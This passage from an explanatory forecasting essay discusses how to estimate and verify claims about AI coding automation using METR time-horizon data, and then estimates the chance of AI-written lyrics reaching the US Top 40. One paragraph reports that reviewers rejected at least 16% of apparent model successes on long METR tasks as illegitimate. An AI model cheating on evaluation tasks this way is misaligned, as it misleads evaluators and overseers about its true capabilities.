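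The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. According to the iXBT article, the agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring model training and 72% when answering technical questions. They succeeded in only 25% of cases when writing code to run and serve models, and 29% when building environments for training and testing them. Someone could therefore make the claim look nearly true or far from true by choosing which tasks to count.

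Even here, there is a serious argument for a high probability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far under 50%. Anyone who agrees must give the claim about ordinary software work a similar chance, since a system that could replace AI researchers could almost certainly handle a week of programming. OpenAI's own results make this hard to accept as a central forecast, but a probability of about 20% leaves some room for it.

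### Who could confirm it?

At the start of 2026, METR's tests were already running out of difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated, meaning the best models were solving too many of the tasks for the results to distinguish between the models.

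Estimates at the top of the scale are very uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range.

A tester could test a model directly on tasks that take a person about 40 hours each, without using METR's curve. If the model completed 25 of 31 tasks, or 81%, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 64% to 91%, so the result wouldn't show whether the true rate was at least 80%. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 246 different tasks. Timing one person on each would take 9,840 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

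Fitting METR's curve requires fewer tasks of exactly 40 hours, but it also requires some much longer ones. A model's 50% horizon is usually four to six times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 hours would have a 50% horizon of 160 to 240 hours. To measure that, testers need tasks that take people four to six working weeks.

Cheating makes the problem worse. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours because the model hadn't solved the task legitimately. At that rate, a model with an apparent success rate of 80% would have a real rate of at most 67%. To have a real rate of 80%, it would need an apparent rate of at least 95%.

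METR's November update added much longer tasks, which may help. But Newsroom America says their lengths are estimates, and Kinniment and colleagues say in the update's title that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure". If a recognised tester has a 40% chance of publishing a convincing result in time, the chance that the claim comes true and somebody confirms it is 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%.

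A person betting on this claim therefore needs to know how the bet will be settled if there is no convincing test. If the claim counts as false in that case, the right probability is about 30%. If the bet is void, the probability stays at 75%, provided testers are equally likely to publish good and bad results.

### When to change the number

A forecaster can decide in advance which results should change the forecast, and by how much. If the 80% horizon grows at a steady rate from 3.1 hours to 40 hours by the end of 2027, it should reach about 12 hours by the end of March. Suppose the chance of a measured 12-hour horizon by then is 80% if the claim is going to come true and 30% if it isn't. The starting probability of 75% is odds of 3:1. If METR reports a 12-hour horizon by then, the odds rise to 8:1, or 89%. If it doesn't, the odds fall to 6:7, or 46%.

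The chance of seeing the result is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 67.5%. The average of the two possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, is still 75%. This holds for any consistent forecaster. Someone who expects the next report to raise their probability on average should raise it now.

Many people seem not to do this. Several forecasters brought their dates forward after METR published its study of Anthropic in November 2026. thezvi welcomed the direction of the change but argued that they should have made much of it months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress. A company's account of its own success deserves less weight than an outside investigation, but it is still a reason for forecasters to move their dates part of the way before an investigation is published.

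Forecasters who revise their numbers find errors in both directions. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR concludes that their month-old predictions for 2026 were far too conservative about software. Greenblatt (2025) describes the opposite error in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. He found that the horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, somewhat faster than every 185 days in 2024 but much slower than he had thought possible.

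### A lyrics claim: AI-written words in the Top 40

Suppose someone claims that a song with AI-written lyrics will reach the US Top 40 by the end of 2028. Here "US Top 40" means the top 40 of the Billboard Hot 100, and "AI-written" means a model wrote most of the words. The claim is about popularity, so it could come true even if the lyrics are dull.

There is no trend to extend, but the claim splits into three parts. An AI-made song has to reach the Top 40, its words have to be AI-written too, and somebody has to establish who wrote them. With illustrative probabilities for each part, given the ones before it, the result is

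0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17

A base rate helps to check the 0.7. TRT World reports that Xania Monet became the first AI artist on the US best-selling charts in September 2025. About five quarters have passed since then without a known AI song in the Top 40, and about eight remain until the end of 2028. For an event that hasn't happened in *n* periods, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of at least one in the next *m* periods at

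*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1) = 8 / (5 + 8 + 1) ≈ 0.57

The rule assumes that the chance is the same in each quarter and uses no prior estimate of its size. It doesn't count near misses such as "Rubberz" and the Korean No. 1, which are a good reason for an estimate above 0.57, and 0.7 is plausible.

New chart rules could lower it again. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece by the songwriting-site owner Steve Canfield, describes rules that the record industry body IFPI began applying in July to charts it manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. An AI-made recording now qualifies for these charts only if it is "substantially human made", among other conditions. The rules don't cover the Hot 100, but if Billboard adopted similar ones, a popular AI song might never appear there, and the songs that qualified would be more likely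 to have human lyrics.

The 0.4 for AI-written lyrics reflects the four best-known chart acts. People wrote the lyrics for two of them, and nobody has established who wrote them for the other two. Writing lyrics is also the easiest way for someone who can't sing or play an instrument to help make a song.

The 0.6 for establishing authorship looks too high. Canfield points out that the industry's new AI labels explicitly leave out lyrics and composition. Billboard uses Deezer's detector to identify AI tracks, but no comparable test can show who wrote a verse. Apple Music has a tag that covers AI-generated lyrics, but it can only be as reliable as the information behind it. Writers have a financial reason to claim a share of the work, since the royalty organisations ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN accept songs made partly by AI but tell writers not to register songs made entirely by AI.

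In January, IFPI Sweden barred a song by the AI artist Jacub from the national chart because it judged the song to be mainly AI-generated. The team behind the song said human songwriters and producers had led the creative process. Chart officials had no test that could confirm or refute this claim.

### Which number matters most

Setting each of the three probabilities to 1 in turn shows how much the answer depends on it:

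| Part of the claim | Probability used | Answer if this part were certain |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-made song reaches the Top 40 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| Its words are AI-written | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Somebody establishes who wrote them | 0.6 | 0.28 |

Evidence about who writes the lyrics matters most, because AI writing them is the least likely part of the forecast and so its probability has the most room to rise. News that the people behind successful AI acts had stopped writing their own lyrics would change the forecast much more than news that AI music had become more popular.

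Small changes in the wording can matter even more:

| Wording | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-made song reaches the Top 40, whoever wrote the words | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| It also has mostly AI-written words, proven or not | 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.28 |
| It also has mostly AI-written words, and somebody establishes this | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.17 |
| AI wrote at least one line, and somebody establishes this | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.34 |

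The 0.8 in the last row is also illustrative. An enthusiast could quote 70% and a sceptic 17% even if they agreed completely about what is likely to happen.

The 0.4 and 0.6 in this calculation have to describe the whole group of AI songs that chart by 2028, however many there are. If they applied to each song separately, and three AI songs reached the Top 40, the chance that at least one had AI-written words and an established author would be 1 − (1 − 0.24)³, or 56%. Multiplying by 0.7 would then give 39%, more than twice the original answer.

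The three parts leave out songs in which a human star sings words from a chatbot, which could also count because the claim doesn't require an AI-made recording. If there is a 50% chance that such a song reaches the Top 40 by the end of 2028, but only a 10% chance that the chatbot's role then becomes known, this route has a 5% chance of meeting the claim. That raises the total from 17% to 21% if this route is independent of the original one.

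If the probability of establishing authorship is a more realistic 0.3, the main route falls to 8% and the total to 13%. This is a better estimate than 17%, but it still depends on several guesses. It should rise if the industry extends its labels to lyrics, or if song generators start recording which words users typed in. A star openly crediting a chatbot with a hit would settle the question, unless the credit was a publicity stunt.
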